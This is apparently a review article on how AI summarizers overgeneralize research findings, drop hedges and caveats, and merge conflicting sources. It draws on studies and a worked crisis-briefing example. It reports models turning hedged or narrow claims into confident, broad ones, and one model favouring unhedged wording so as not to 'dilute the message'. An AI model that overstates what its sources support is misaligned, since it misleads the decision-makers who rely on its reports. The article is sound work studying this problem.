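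On full articles, the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized, but the models' summaries did. Their odds of containing a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times those of the articles and 4.85 times those of the expert summaries (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30 percent of expert summaries generalized, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68 percent of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as often. Utrecht University's press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes this ratio as "nearly five times as likely", which many readers will wrongly take to mean five times as often.

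That ratio also pools very different systems, from GPT-4 Turbo at about 2 to DeepSeek at about 29. It excludes Claude models, which did best on abstracts, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not run any on the full articles. Specialists wrote the human summaries for other specialists. University press officers, who have reasons to promote their colleagues' work, might have done no better than the models.

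### Two settings that changed the result

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At 0, the most predictable setting, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower than at 0.7. This is a large effect for such a simple change, though many chat interfaces don't let users make it.

Peters and Chin-Yee also tried a prompt that told models not to introduce any inaccuracies. Strangely, the odds of a generalized conclusion rose by a factor of 1.90 (confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The number of abstracts whose conclusions were broadened rose from 48 to 61 for ChatGPT-4o and from 29 to 67 for DeepSeek, but fell from 14 to 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A third prompt, which told models to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

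Nobody knows why the accuracy prompt backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to how people who try not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one, but they did not test this explanation, and they warn against treating models as human. A simpler possibility is that the prompt didn't identify scope as part of accuracy. That would explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse.

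### Is a broader sentence an exaggeration?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepts the counts but disputes what they mean. Abstracts are short and cautious by design, so a study that uses the abstract as its baseline will score almost any interpretation as an error. In discussion sections, scientists routinely go further than the summaries did, connecting results to earlier work, speculating about causes and explaining why a small effect might matter. Readers expect some of this from a summary. Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee measured fidelity to a text, and that their method can't distinguish exaggeration from an inference a competent reader would make.

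The last point is correct, and Peters and Chin-Yee concede it. They did not judge whether any conclusion was warranted, and they regard warranted generalization as an essential part of science. They use the source as the standard because the scientists may have limited their claim to what the evidence would support. A summary that widens the claim overrides that decision, and the reader can't tell that it has.

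Grawitch's premise about cautious abstracts holds for only half of the sample. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion, but 88 of the 100 from general science journals did. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, also provides evidence against the premise. Thelwall used the model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the eight, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, where Grawitch expects the most freedom. However, one model did all the rating, all the journals have the same publisher, and strength of claim is not quite the same as scope. The test on full articles is a more direct reply, because it compared the summaries with the whole article and they still went beyond it.

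The rest of the objection depends on whether readers understand "statins reduce heart attacks" and "statins reduced heart attacks in this trial" in the same way. If they do, replacing the second with the first is harmless.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 432 people, 192 of whom had no postgraduate degree and counted as laypeople. Each person rated 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and biomedicine. Six were generic, six were in the past tense, and six had a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The wording rotated between participants so that every finding appeared in all three forms. Participants rated, among other things, how widely each finding applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

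Wording changed how broadly people thought a finding applied. They rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than generic ones, and hedged versions 0.30 points lower. Shown the same generic statements, psychologists gave ratings 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 gave ratings 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 0.53 points higher.

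This weakens the idea that a summary only spells out what any reader would infer, because readers infer different things. A toxicologist who writes "activated carbon removes the toxin" may mean it more narrowly than a mayor will take it. The result also partly supports Grawitch, because a third of a point on a five-point scale is a modest effect and laypeople took even past-tense findings to apply quite broadly. A change of tense by itself may therefore do less harm than the 2025 coding implies. Peters and colleagues presented each sentence without context, so some ratings may reflect how broad a sentence sounded rather than what the person believed.

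They also asked which wording best reported a solid result of medium size. Among the people who chose one, 64 percent preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6 percent preferred the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version in 26 of its 50 runs, with the explanation in one of those runs that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it twice. The result fits what Peters and Chin-Yee found in ChatGPT-4o, although choosing between sentences is a different task from writing a summary.

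A leader does need the kind of interpretation that Grawitch defends. The mayor wants to know whether the filters will work outside the harbour district. But a prediction about that is a separate claim from the finding, so the summary should give it its own sentence and say who made it: "The team tested only harbour-district homes. The water company's engineers expect similar results elsewhere." If the model merges that expectation with the finding, the mayor won't know to ask the engineers what it is based on.

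### Models of late 2025 and 2026

All the models in the 2025 study are now old. Grawitch ran the study's three prompts on newer ones, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the shifts did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls this anecdotal, and the evidence is weaker still because the models were summarizing Peters and Chin-Yee's own article. That article describes the error at length and warns against it, which may have led the models to avoid it.

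A much larger test is less reassuring. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. They define smoothing as drawing a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the cited documents, taken together, can support. To measure it, they have a model extract the main conclusions of a report. For each conclusion, one agent then collects supporting passages from the cited documents, and a second agent collects passages that limit or contradict it. After software has grouped the passages by topic, a model judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On one of the four question sets, ResearcherBench, the percentages of conclusions with high scores were:

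| System | Material smoothing (3 to 5) | Severe smoothing (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5 | 3.6 |
| QUEST | 55.2 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5 | 6.2 |
| DR Tulu | 61.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4 | 35.3 |

In one example, the evidence showed that some image-recognition models had performed well with less training computation in particular comparisons. The report concluded that the whole class was "less prone to overfitting", although such models can overfit more when data are scarce. Asking which of two approaches was more promising produced more smoothing, apparently because the systems dropped qualifications to justify a choice. A mayor might ask the same kind of question, such as "Should we evacuate or keep people indoors?"

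These percentages aren't comparable to the 2025 ones. The score combines scope with overconfidence and neglect of contrary evidence, which are separate problems. The judge is also fairly strict. A human annotator gave a score of 3 or higher to 62 percent of the conclusions that the judge scored that high. Luna opened only 19 percent of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2 percent, and both relied on search snippets for the rest.

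Singha Roy and colleagues therefore reran two of the systems with the full text of the cited documents in the input, which is close to how a model would write the harbour briefing. Material smoothing fell only from 29 to 23 percent for Luna and from 61 to 51 percent for Sonnet 5. By this judge's standard, Sonnet 5 still overstated about half of its main conclusions.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, found far less widening. They had fourteen models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quote to each claim. A model judge found that claims covered too wide a group of patients, compared with their quotes, in only about 1 to 4 percent of cases. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues checked individual sentences that answered specific questions, while Singha Roy and colleagues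 checked overall conclusions drawn from many documents. Guidelines also already state their advice in general terms, which leaves less room to widen it. If that explanation is right, the risk is greatest in the takeaway sentences, which make up nearly all of a one-page crisis briefing.

The 2025 rates are not reliable estimates for current models. They ranged from 18 to 89 percent among six models in the same test, and the order of the companies has since changed. In a 2026 test, the Claude models smoothed more than the GPT-5.6 models did, so the 2025 advice to choose Claude for its narrower summaries, which was based on older models, is out of date. Current systems do still tend to claim too much, as the earlier models did. Neither 2026 test repeated the coding of the three shifts, and neither included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

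Researchers make the same mistake when they write about AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that 52.5 percent of AI-evaluation abstracts generalize from particular models to AI as a class. The headline of Utrecht University's press release does this too, describing "most leading chatbots" in the present tense when the result was about six of ten models, the latest of them tested in March 2025.

### Instructions and tense

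In the 2026 experiment, Singha Roy and colleagues added instructions to calibrate claims to the evidence. Without the full documents, the instructions made little difference for Luna and helped Sonnet 5 somewhat. When the models also had the full documents, material smoothing fell to 12 percent for Luna and 25 percent for Sonnet 5, less than half the original rates. A general request for accuracy had backfired in the 2025 study, so naming the error in the prompt seems worthwhile, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove that this explains the better results.

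Peters and Chin-Yee recommend requiring the past tense for results. They did not test this, and their measure would overstate its benefit because their coders counted the present tense as a sign of overgeneralization. Still, the rule is easy to follow and check. In the later study by Peters and colleagues, readers found past-tense statements slightly more credible than generic ones, so the change need not make a briefing less convincing.

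For a lay reader, however, a past-tense sentence also needs the place, the number and the date. Without them, a mayor could apply "Household filters removed the toxin" to the whole city. The past tense can also mislead. One participant in the 2026 study pointed out that "was effective" may suggest a treatment "used to be effective but now it is not", and in an emergency people could naturally read "the water was safe" the same way.

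### Required fields

One way to get them is to have the model fill in a form for each finding before it writes any prose. For the harbour report, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the team tested | Household filters in 20 harbour-district homes |
| Result | Filters removed the toxin in 18 |
| Exceptions | The two homes with low water pressure |
| Date of the tests | Not stated |
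| Team's recommendation | None |

An empty field is easier to notice than a missing phrase. Here the form shows that nobody knows when the team ran its tests, and "None" in the last row makes it harder to mistakenly include "residents should use filters" in the briefing as the team's advice.

*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict way to keep the conclusions of statistical reports as narrow as the evidence. The software first builds a ledger that records each claim's source, numbers, direction of effect and strongest allowed wording. Rules then check every claim for known risks and can weaken the allowed wording but never strengthen it. A fixed template prints the numbers, and the language model writes only the sentences that connect them. In one dataset, a comparison of brain scans from obese and normal-weight people found 10,041 differences in connectivity,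 of which 8 remained after adjustment for body mass index. The ledger stores both numbers as a single claim, so the report can't present the first without the second.

Fan and colleagues compared ledger-based reports with reports a model wrote freely. When they generated reports repeatedly from the same brain-scan results, the numbers overlapped by 98.5 percent with the ledger-based method and 32.3 percent with free writing. The ledger-based reports averaged 0.75 strong, unhedged statements each, compared with 2.95 for free writing. People also checked 120 clinical-trial reports per method and found that 14 of the freely written ones reversed the direction of the result, while none of the ledger-based ones did.

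The method starts from structured results, but press releases and anonymous posts aren't structured. For the harbour, a person or a model would have to fill in the ledger from prose, and the software would then consistently reproduce any mistake in it. Fan and colleagues also left out trials that found no significant difference, but a mayor might urgently need to know if the filters made no difference.

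Stating the scope of a finding also takes more words. "Household filters removed the toxin in 18 of 20 harbour-district homes tested. They failed in the two with low water pressure" is 21 words long, and the overgeneralized version is 8. In the experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues, the reports with the least smoothing were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals. In a 500-word briefing, keeping every finding narrow means reporting fewer findings, so whoever commissions the briefing should decide which to leave out.

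### Comparing scope claim by claim

The last remedy is to compare the scope of each conclusion in the draft with that of the passage it came from. This means checking whether both cover the same people, places and period, whether the numbers and conditions match, and whether any recommendation in the draft also appears in the source. A page holds perhaps 20 such claims, which one person can check in an evening if the passages are already available.

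Generating the summary again is a poor way to check whether its conclusions are too broad. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled several responses to each prompt and used software to group them by meaning. When the model made an error on a set of financial summaries, all the responses fell into one group 99 percent of the time. The software may have been too coarse to detect a missing qualifier, which is another reason not to treat agreement between drafts as a sign that the scope is right.

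Asking the model for quotes makes the comparison faster, but a quote may not support the whole claim. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 supplied a word-for-word quote for 98 percent of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37 percent of the claims. The missing support was usually elsewhere in the sections the model had received, and searching for it raised the figure to 85 percent. A claim that goes further than its quote may therefore still be supported by the source, but the checker has to go back to the source to find out. When Zhang and colleagues told models that quotes must support every point of a claim, most of the models did better.

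An accurate quote can still overstate the scope of a finding if it ends too early. "Household filters removed the toxin from tap water" is a word-for-word quote from the harbour report, but it stops just before "in 18 of the 20 harbour-district homes", so it appears to confirm the overgeneralization. Requiring whole sentences would restore the number and the district, but the quote would still omit the failure at low water pressure, which comes two sentences later in the report.

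## Keeping caveats and degrees of certainty

The harbour report also includes the sentence "The toxin probably came from the Eastside chemical plant" between the filter results and the failure at low water pressure. The phrase "in 18 of the 20 harbour-district homes" shows how widely a result applies, and "probably" shows how sure the team is. These can vary separately. The team is sure about its 20 homes but knows little about the rest of the city. Its claim about the plant concerns only one place, but the team is less sure of it. A summary that drops "probably" can therefore mislead readers about certainty even if it keeps every number and district name.

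### How a claim becomes more certain

A summary can become more certain than its source through small changes that look like ordinary editing. Suppose the hospital's notice reads: "Vomiting is associated with drinking water from the north pump. We have low confidence in this, because only 11 patients have answered our questions." "Associated with" means only that the two occur together. People who live near the pump may also have breathed fumes from the harbour or bought fish at the same market.

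A first summary might describe the vomiting as "linked to" the water, which some readers will take to mean that the water caused it. A second might state that the water "causes" vomiting. The sentence about confidence is easy to cut because it doesn't report an event. The mayor then reads "Water from the north pump causes vomiting" and has no reason to ask about the fish.

### What one lost word changes

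US intelligence analysts use a fixed scale for words like "probably". It comes from Directive 203 of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5 |
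| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20 |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45 |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55 |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80 |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95 |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99 |

On this scale, "the toxin probably came from the plant" leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that it came from somewhere else. Without "probably", a reader may take the claim as at least almost certain and put that chance at 5 percent or less, at most a quarter of what the original wording implied. The mayor may be justified in sending divers to inspect a ship in the harbour if the chance of another source is one in three, but perhaps not if it is one in fifty.

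The effect grows when one claim depends on another. Suppose the toxin probably came from the plant and, if it did, the plant is probably still leaking. If "probably" means a 55 to 80 percent chance, the chance that the plant is poisoning the water now is 30 to 64 percent, so it may well be below 50 percent. A summary that drops both hedges states as fact that the plant is poisoning the water.

The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment, which depends on things like the quality and quantity of sources. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, and low confidence that a second leak is "likely" if the only source is an anonymous post. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This is sensible, but it means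 a summarizer can lose the confidence level by omitting one sentence.

The scale applies only to US intelligence analysts. A field team that writes "probably" may never have seen it, so a summary shouldn't replace that word with "55 to 80 percent".

### How often models raise certainty

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased each sentence or adapted it, the findings for newspaper readers and the radiology sentences for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then compared each rewrite with its original, without being told which was which, and chose the one that expressed more certainty.

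GPT-5.4-nano, the best of the five models on average, changed the certainty in 30 percent of its rewrites, and Llama 3.3 70B, the worst, changed it in 49 percent. Most of the models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Individual verdicts are not very reliable, because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. Agreement among 129 human raters was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge matched the raters' average better than a typical rater did, so the overall direction is more credible than any single score.

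The test closest to a briefing used whole documents (500 academic abstracts and 800 radiology reports) and included a summarizing task modelled on a literature review. For the abstracts, certainty changed in 15 to 25 percent of the claims the judge could match, and it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. For the radiology reports, it changed in only 2 to 5 percent of sentences. Belem and colleagues haven't yet checked these document-level scores against human ratings.

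*Possible or Definite?* (2026) found far larger losses in medical text. This benchmark has 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 labels that place statements on a five-level scale of uncertainty. When three models summarized or revised the documents, each kept the original level less than half the time. They turned about two in five of the statements they retained into definite claims. The two results probably differ so much because Belem and colleagues counted every matched sentence, including those with no doubt to lose, while the benchmark tracks labelled statements and counts even a move between neighbouring levels as an error. The benchmark's results are therefore a better guide to what will happen to a "possible" in the harbour reports.

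Informal hedges may be the most likely to be lost. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) counted hedges in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos before and after compression. Summarizing tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones became slightly more common. This could matter for crisis briefings, which may draw on phone notes and social media posts, where formal hedges such as "the evidence suggests" are rare.

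Repeated rewriting can add to the problem. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output, most of the change in the scientific findings came in the first round, but the change in the radiology sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one round and 40 percent after five, while the share in which it had lowered certainty barely changed. This is another reason to avoid merging summaries in pairs.

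Neither a larger model nor a lower temperature reliably prevents these distortions. In the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent of findings, compared with 75 percent for Haiku 4.5, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. A lower temperature reduced overgeneralization in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 made changes in certainty more common, and most of the extra changes increased certainty.

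### What a model's own "probably" is worth

A model may also replace a source's hedge with one of its own. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each hedge a model uses reflects a stable level of the model's own confidence. They asked 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to use an uncertainty word when unsure. To estimate the confidence behind each sentence, they asked the question again several times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. A model's confidence level for "I think", for example, is the average of these estimates across all its sentences containing that phrase.

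These averages predicted the confidence behind new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Different words also had similar averages, so a change of word often signalled little change in confidence. Much of the apparent consistency in how models ranked the words across datasets came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

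This experiment measured models' confidence in their own answers, rather than how they report other people's confidence. It still suggests that a model's "probably" is a poor substitute for the field team's. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several earlier studies that also found a weak link between models' uncertainty words and their underlying confidence.

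### When the user wants advice

A mayor who asks for a summary often wants a recommendation too. Peters and Chin-Yee counted an added recommendation as a broadened conclusion, but a request for advice might also affect how models treat the evidence. Okumura (2026) studied this in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, using six scenarios about companies that adopt generative AI. In one, consultants' average report-writing time fell by 40 percent after their firm introduced AI tools, but the firm may have improved its workflow at the same time.

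Each scenario had an academic prompt, which asked whether the data showed that AI had caused the change, and an advisory prompt, which asked for help with a management decision. Four models answered each prompt ten times, for a total of 480 trials. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers from 0 to 3, and those that scored at least 2 counted as showing "causal caution". To score 2 or more, an answer had to name a specific problem with the causal claim, such as a third factor that could explain both trends.

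In a second experiment, Okumura ran the advisory prompts again and followed each answer with one request: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The percentages of answers that showed causal caution were:

| Model | Academic prompt | Advisory prompt | Advisory prompt, after the follow-up | Recovery among answers that first lacked caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
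| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 93.3 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 | 71.4 |

Five of the six advisory prompts asked for a concrete plan or a rationale, such as how to explain the benefits of AI to win an investment committee's approval. Only 1 of the 200 answers to these prompts showed causal caution. The sixth prompt, about the consultants, ended with "How should we judge this?", and 34 of its 40 answers showed causal caution.

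Okumura concludes that requests for action suppress caution that the models are able to express, but the models may instead have omitted it because most advisory prompts lacked the relevant statistics. The methods section describes the statistics as identical in both conditions, but the appendix shows that five of the six advisory prompts left them out. In one of these, the user's boss has ordered the department to adopt AI, and the user wants an implementation plan. Every trial in the first experiment was a new session, so the model had been given no correlation to be cautious about. The only advisory prompt that repeated the figure was the one about the consultants, where the models mostly remained cautious. Okumura left the figures out on purpose, to change the context of the question and not its information, but omitting them changed the information too.

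The consultants' scenario is the closest match to a briefing because its sources are in the input, and its result is much less alarming than 1 in 200. Singha Roy and colleagues provide better evidence that asking for a verdict affects summaries. Their research systems overstated sources more when users asked which of two approaches was more promising.

Okumura's study has other limits. It tests advice, not summaries, all six scenarios come from one domain, and the prompts were in Japanese. The judge was also one of the models under test. Okumura checked 50 of its scores by hand and agreed with 90 percent of them, but all 50 were for Opus 4.7's own advisory answers. The follow-up result is more reliable, though it shows only that models can discuss causes when a user asks.

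*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

### People drop caveats too

Models often summarize text that someone has already condensed. In some of the journals that Thelwall studied, including *Healthcare* and *Molecules*, abstracts made stronger claims than the discussions or the conclusions. A model given only an abstract could match its degree of certainty and still produce a summary more confident than the full paper. The same may be true of executive summaries, which is a reason to give the model the full reports.

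The best-documented case of caveats lost in a government summary involved no language model. On 1 October 2002, the US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Three days later, the director of central intelligence published an unclassified white paper with nearly the same key judgments. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two:

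| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that" Iraq has some lethal agents | Iraq has some lethal agents |
| Chemical production | "We assess that" Baghdad has begun making mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX again | Baghdad has begun making chemical agents again, "probably including" those four |
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", Saddam Hussein probably has 100 to 500 metric tons | Saddam "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |

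In the last row, "probably" survived and the admission of thin evidence did not. The white paper kept the likelihood and lost the confidence.

The official responsible for the white paper told the committee's staff that he had advised against using "we" in the paper "purely for stylistic reasons", because it might appear without a named author. He also thought that the heading "key judgments" made clear that the claims were judgments. But a 1998 white paper on the same subject had used "we" only once and still included phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that omitting the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. Its vice chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, said that the changes "broke all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions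 Were Made to CIA Document*.

Haste had already damaged the classified version, which was written in three weeks instead of the usual months. A CIA analyst regretted that it stated without caveats that Iraq was pursuing uranium from Africa, and partly blamed the rush. A State Department analyst said that with more time, the key judgments would have better reflected the body of the estimate, and noted that many readers read only the key judgments.

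Keeping the caveats would have shown the public how little the agencies knew, though it would not have corrected the estimate, which the National Intelligence University calls "flawed analysis". According to the university, this estimate and the September 11 attacks led Congress to require reviews of how analysts express uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

We can't tell how often people do this from one case in which a war was at stake. Belem and colleagues offer a rough comparison from science news, in which their judge found a change in certainty in 24 percent of human-written news versions of the findings and 44 to 75 percent of the models' versions. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the journalists may have had other information and aims.

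### Does training for helpfulness explain it?

Many researchers suspect that models learn to sound confident, and *The Polite Liar* (2025) sets out the argument. Developers ask people to choose the better of two answers. They use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. If people tend to prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one, the training rewards confidence whether or not the evidence justifies it.

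The most direct support for this hypothesis is a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which Belem and colleagues summarize. It compared how models at different stages of training answered questions, and a preference for words that strengthen certainty appeared after training on human feedback. The preference data also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Okumura's follow-up result fits the hypothesis too, because the models could express caution but usually did so only when asked.

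Other evidence suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.3 70B was also trained to follow instructions, yet it lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it. The type of text mattered a great deal, and some models changed certainty far more often when they wrote for a newspaper. They may have learned the habits of science journalism from their training text. People remove caveats too, as the officials who wrote the white paper did. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between whether a model already believed a claim and whether it strengthened that claim.

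Models can use more vague hedges than people do. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 model-written essays with 150 written by people. The models' essays had twice the density of "performed hesitancy", meaning phrases that sound uncertain without identifying any particular doubt. The prompts told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may explain some of the difference. Counting hedges could still miss a lost caveat, because a briefing that drops the team's "probably" but calls the situation "complex and evolving" may contain as many hedges as the original.

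Training on human feedback probably contributes to the loss of hedges, but the evidence for this comes from question answering. A direct test would be to give a model the same hedged sentences before and after that training and compare the rewrites. Meanwhile, the newspaper results are a reason not to ask for a "punchy" or "news-style" briefing.

### Separating evidence from advice

ODNI requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. A user can make a similar separation with two requests. In the first, the user names the decision so that the model has a basis for selecting relevant evidence, but asks only for what the sources report and with how much certainty. In the second, made in a new session, the user provides the resulting evidence page and asks for options based on it. Okumura proposed a similar split, with one agent drafting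 proposals and another checking their causal claims, but did not test it.

### A second pass for caution

Okumura's follow-up is only one sentence, so it can be used on any advice. The equivalent for a summary is to show the model each sentence next to its source passage and ask whether the claim is less certain in the source.

Questions to a model about certainty should be simple. *CalBrief* (2026) tested a system that labelled the strength of the evidence behind 96 takeaways from scientific papers. The system was too cautious, and the same models did better when prompted directly. Most of the loss came from using four labels instead of two. In *Possible or Definite?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked two statements by uncertainty correctly 86 percent of the time, but only 48 percent with five statements, and it had trouble telling "probable" from "possible". A model can therefore help find hedges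 that a summary has dropped, but a person should check whether the remaining hedges have changed in strength.

### Copying the source's words

Telling a model to preserve certainty helps only partly. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave certainty unchanged. Together they reduced the share of rewrites with altered certainty from 51 to 40 percent for paraphrases and from 64 to 42 percent for news. The instruction about certainty made increases in certainty about as common as decreases, but that balance does little to help a reader who acts on a single altered sentence.

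A stricter rule is to copy the source's terms verbatim. Belem and colleagues did not test this, but it leaves the model less to judge and is easy to check. The form for each finding needs two more fields, shown here for three claims:

| Claim | Source's words on likelihood or cause | Source's words on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The toxin came from the Eastside plant | "probably" | None |
| North-pump water and vomiting | "associated with" | "low confidence", "only 11 patients" |
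| Second leak upriver | "pretty sure" | None |

If a government briefing summarizes an anonymous post that says "pretty sure", it should keep that phrase, even if it looks out of place, because a more formal one would make the claim seem more authoritative than it is. The briefing should also name the source of each such phrase, because a hospital and a field team may not mean the same thing by "likely".

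Once the draft is ready, a text search can confirm that each phrase is still there, and a person can check that it is still attached to the right claim. The search has to cover both columns. In the Iraq white paper, a search for "probably" would have found the word in the sentence about the stockpile, but it would not have revealed that the agencies' admission that they had little specific information was missing.

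## Merging sources that disagree

When a model summarizes several documents instead of one, it has to convey what they state and also decide whose account to use, whether to mention a conflict, and whether sources that agree are independent of one another. If the prompt doesn't settle these questions, the model does, and someone who reads only the summary can't see how. The summary can copy a field team's "probably" and an anonymous post's "pretty sure" word for word and still mislead if it omits a report that contradicts both.

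False consensus occurs when a summary presents conflicting accounts as one agreed account. Double counting occurs when a reader or a model counts several reports that repeat the same source as independent evidence. Each makes the other worse, because a claim repeated in four documents looks like the majority view, so the one document that disputes it looks safe to drop.

### Five reports and one cable

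Suppose the mayor wants to know whether the leak at the Eastside plant has stopped. Five reports address this, and three of them rely on the same cable, an official message from the regional environment office:

| Report | What it states | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article | The leak has stopped | The 06:00 cable |
| Television transcript | The leak has stopped | The 06:00 cable |
| City bulletin | The leak has stopped | The 06:00 cable, which it doesn't mention |
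| Drone team's log | No discharge from the main outfall at 07:00 | Own observation |
| Fire crew's message | Liquid still running from a side pipe at 09:00 | Own observation |

A summary that smooths over disagreement between sources might read, "Multiple sources confirm that the leak at the Eastside plant has stopped." The claim that the leak has stopped would pass Wan and colleagues' check, which requires only one supporting document.

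A little arithmetic shows what the copies do to a reader's judgment. Assume that each independent report is right 65 percent of the time, the reliability that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, use for their simulated reports, and that the mayor starts with no opinion. Each report that the leak has stopped multiplies the odds by 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86, and each report that it hasn't divides them by the same number. Counting documents gives four against one, which leaves odds of 1.86³, or 6.4 to 1, and an 86 percent chance that the leak has stopped. Counting origins gives two against one, and a chance of 65 percent. The copies have cut the apparent chance that the plant is still leaking from 35 percent to 14. (Equal reliability is a simplification. A fire crew standing next to the pipe probably deserves more weight than a cable sent three hours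 earlier.)

The drone team and the fire crew may also both be right, because one watched the main outfall and the other watched a side pipe. The smoothed sentence omits the details that would let the mayor work this out.

### How much disagreement survives

*Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiverseSumm, a set of 245 news stories with ten articles each, to measure how well models summarize differing accounts. Each story has questions that its articles answer differently, with an average of 3.4 distinct groups of answers per question. People checked how many of those answers each model's summary included and whether the articles supported each summary sentence.

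The articles supported 96 percent of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries, but the summaries included only 37 percent of the articles' differing answers. GPT-4's context window was then too small for the full articles, so the researchers first cut each one to its five most important sentences, which must have removed some answers. But a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a larger window received the full articles and still covered only 36 percent.

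Those are 2023 models. In *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a later model, GPT-4o, on the same stories with a plain one-step prompt. It covered 55 percent, but they used a model judge instead of human raters, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

Coverage scores don't show whose accounts go missing. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) studied this with 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates. They tested five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each summary, another model tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech.

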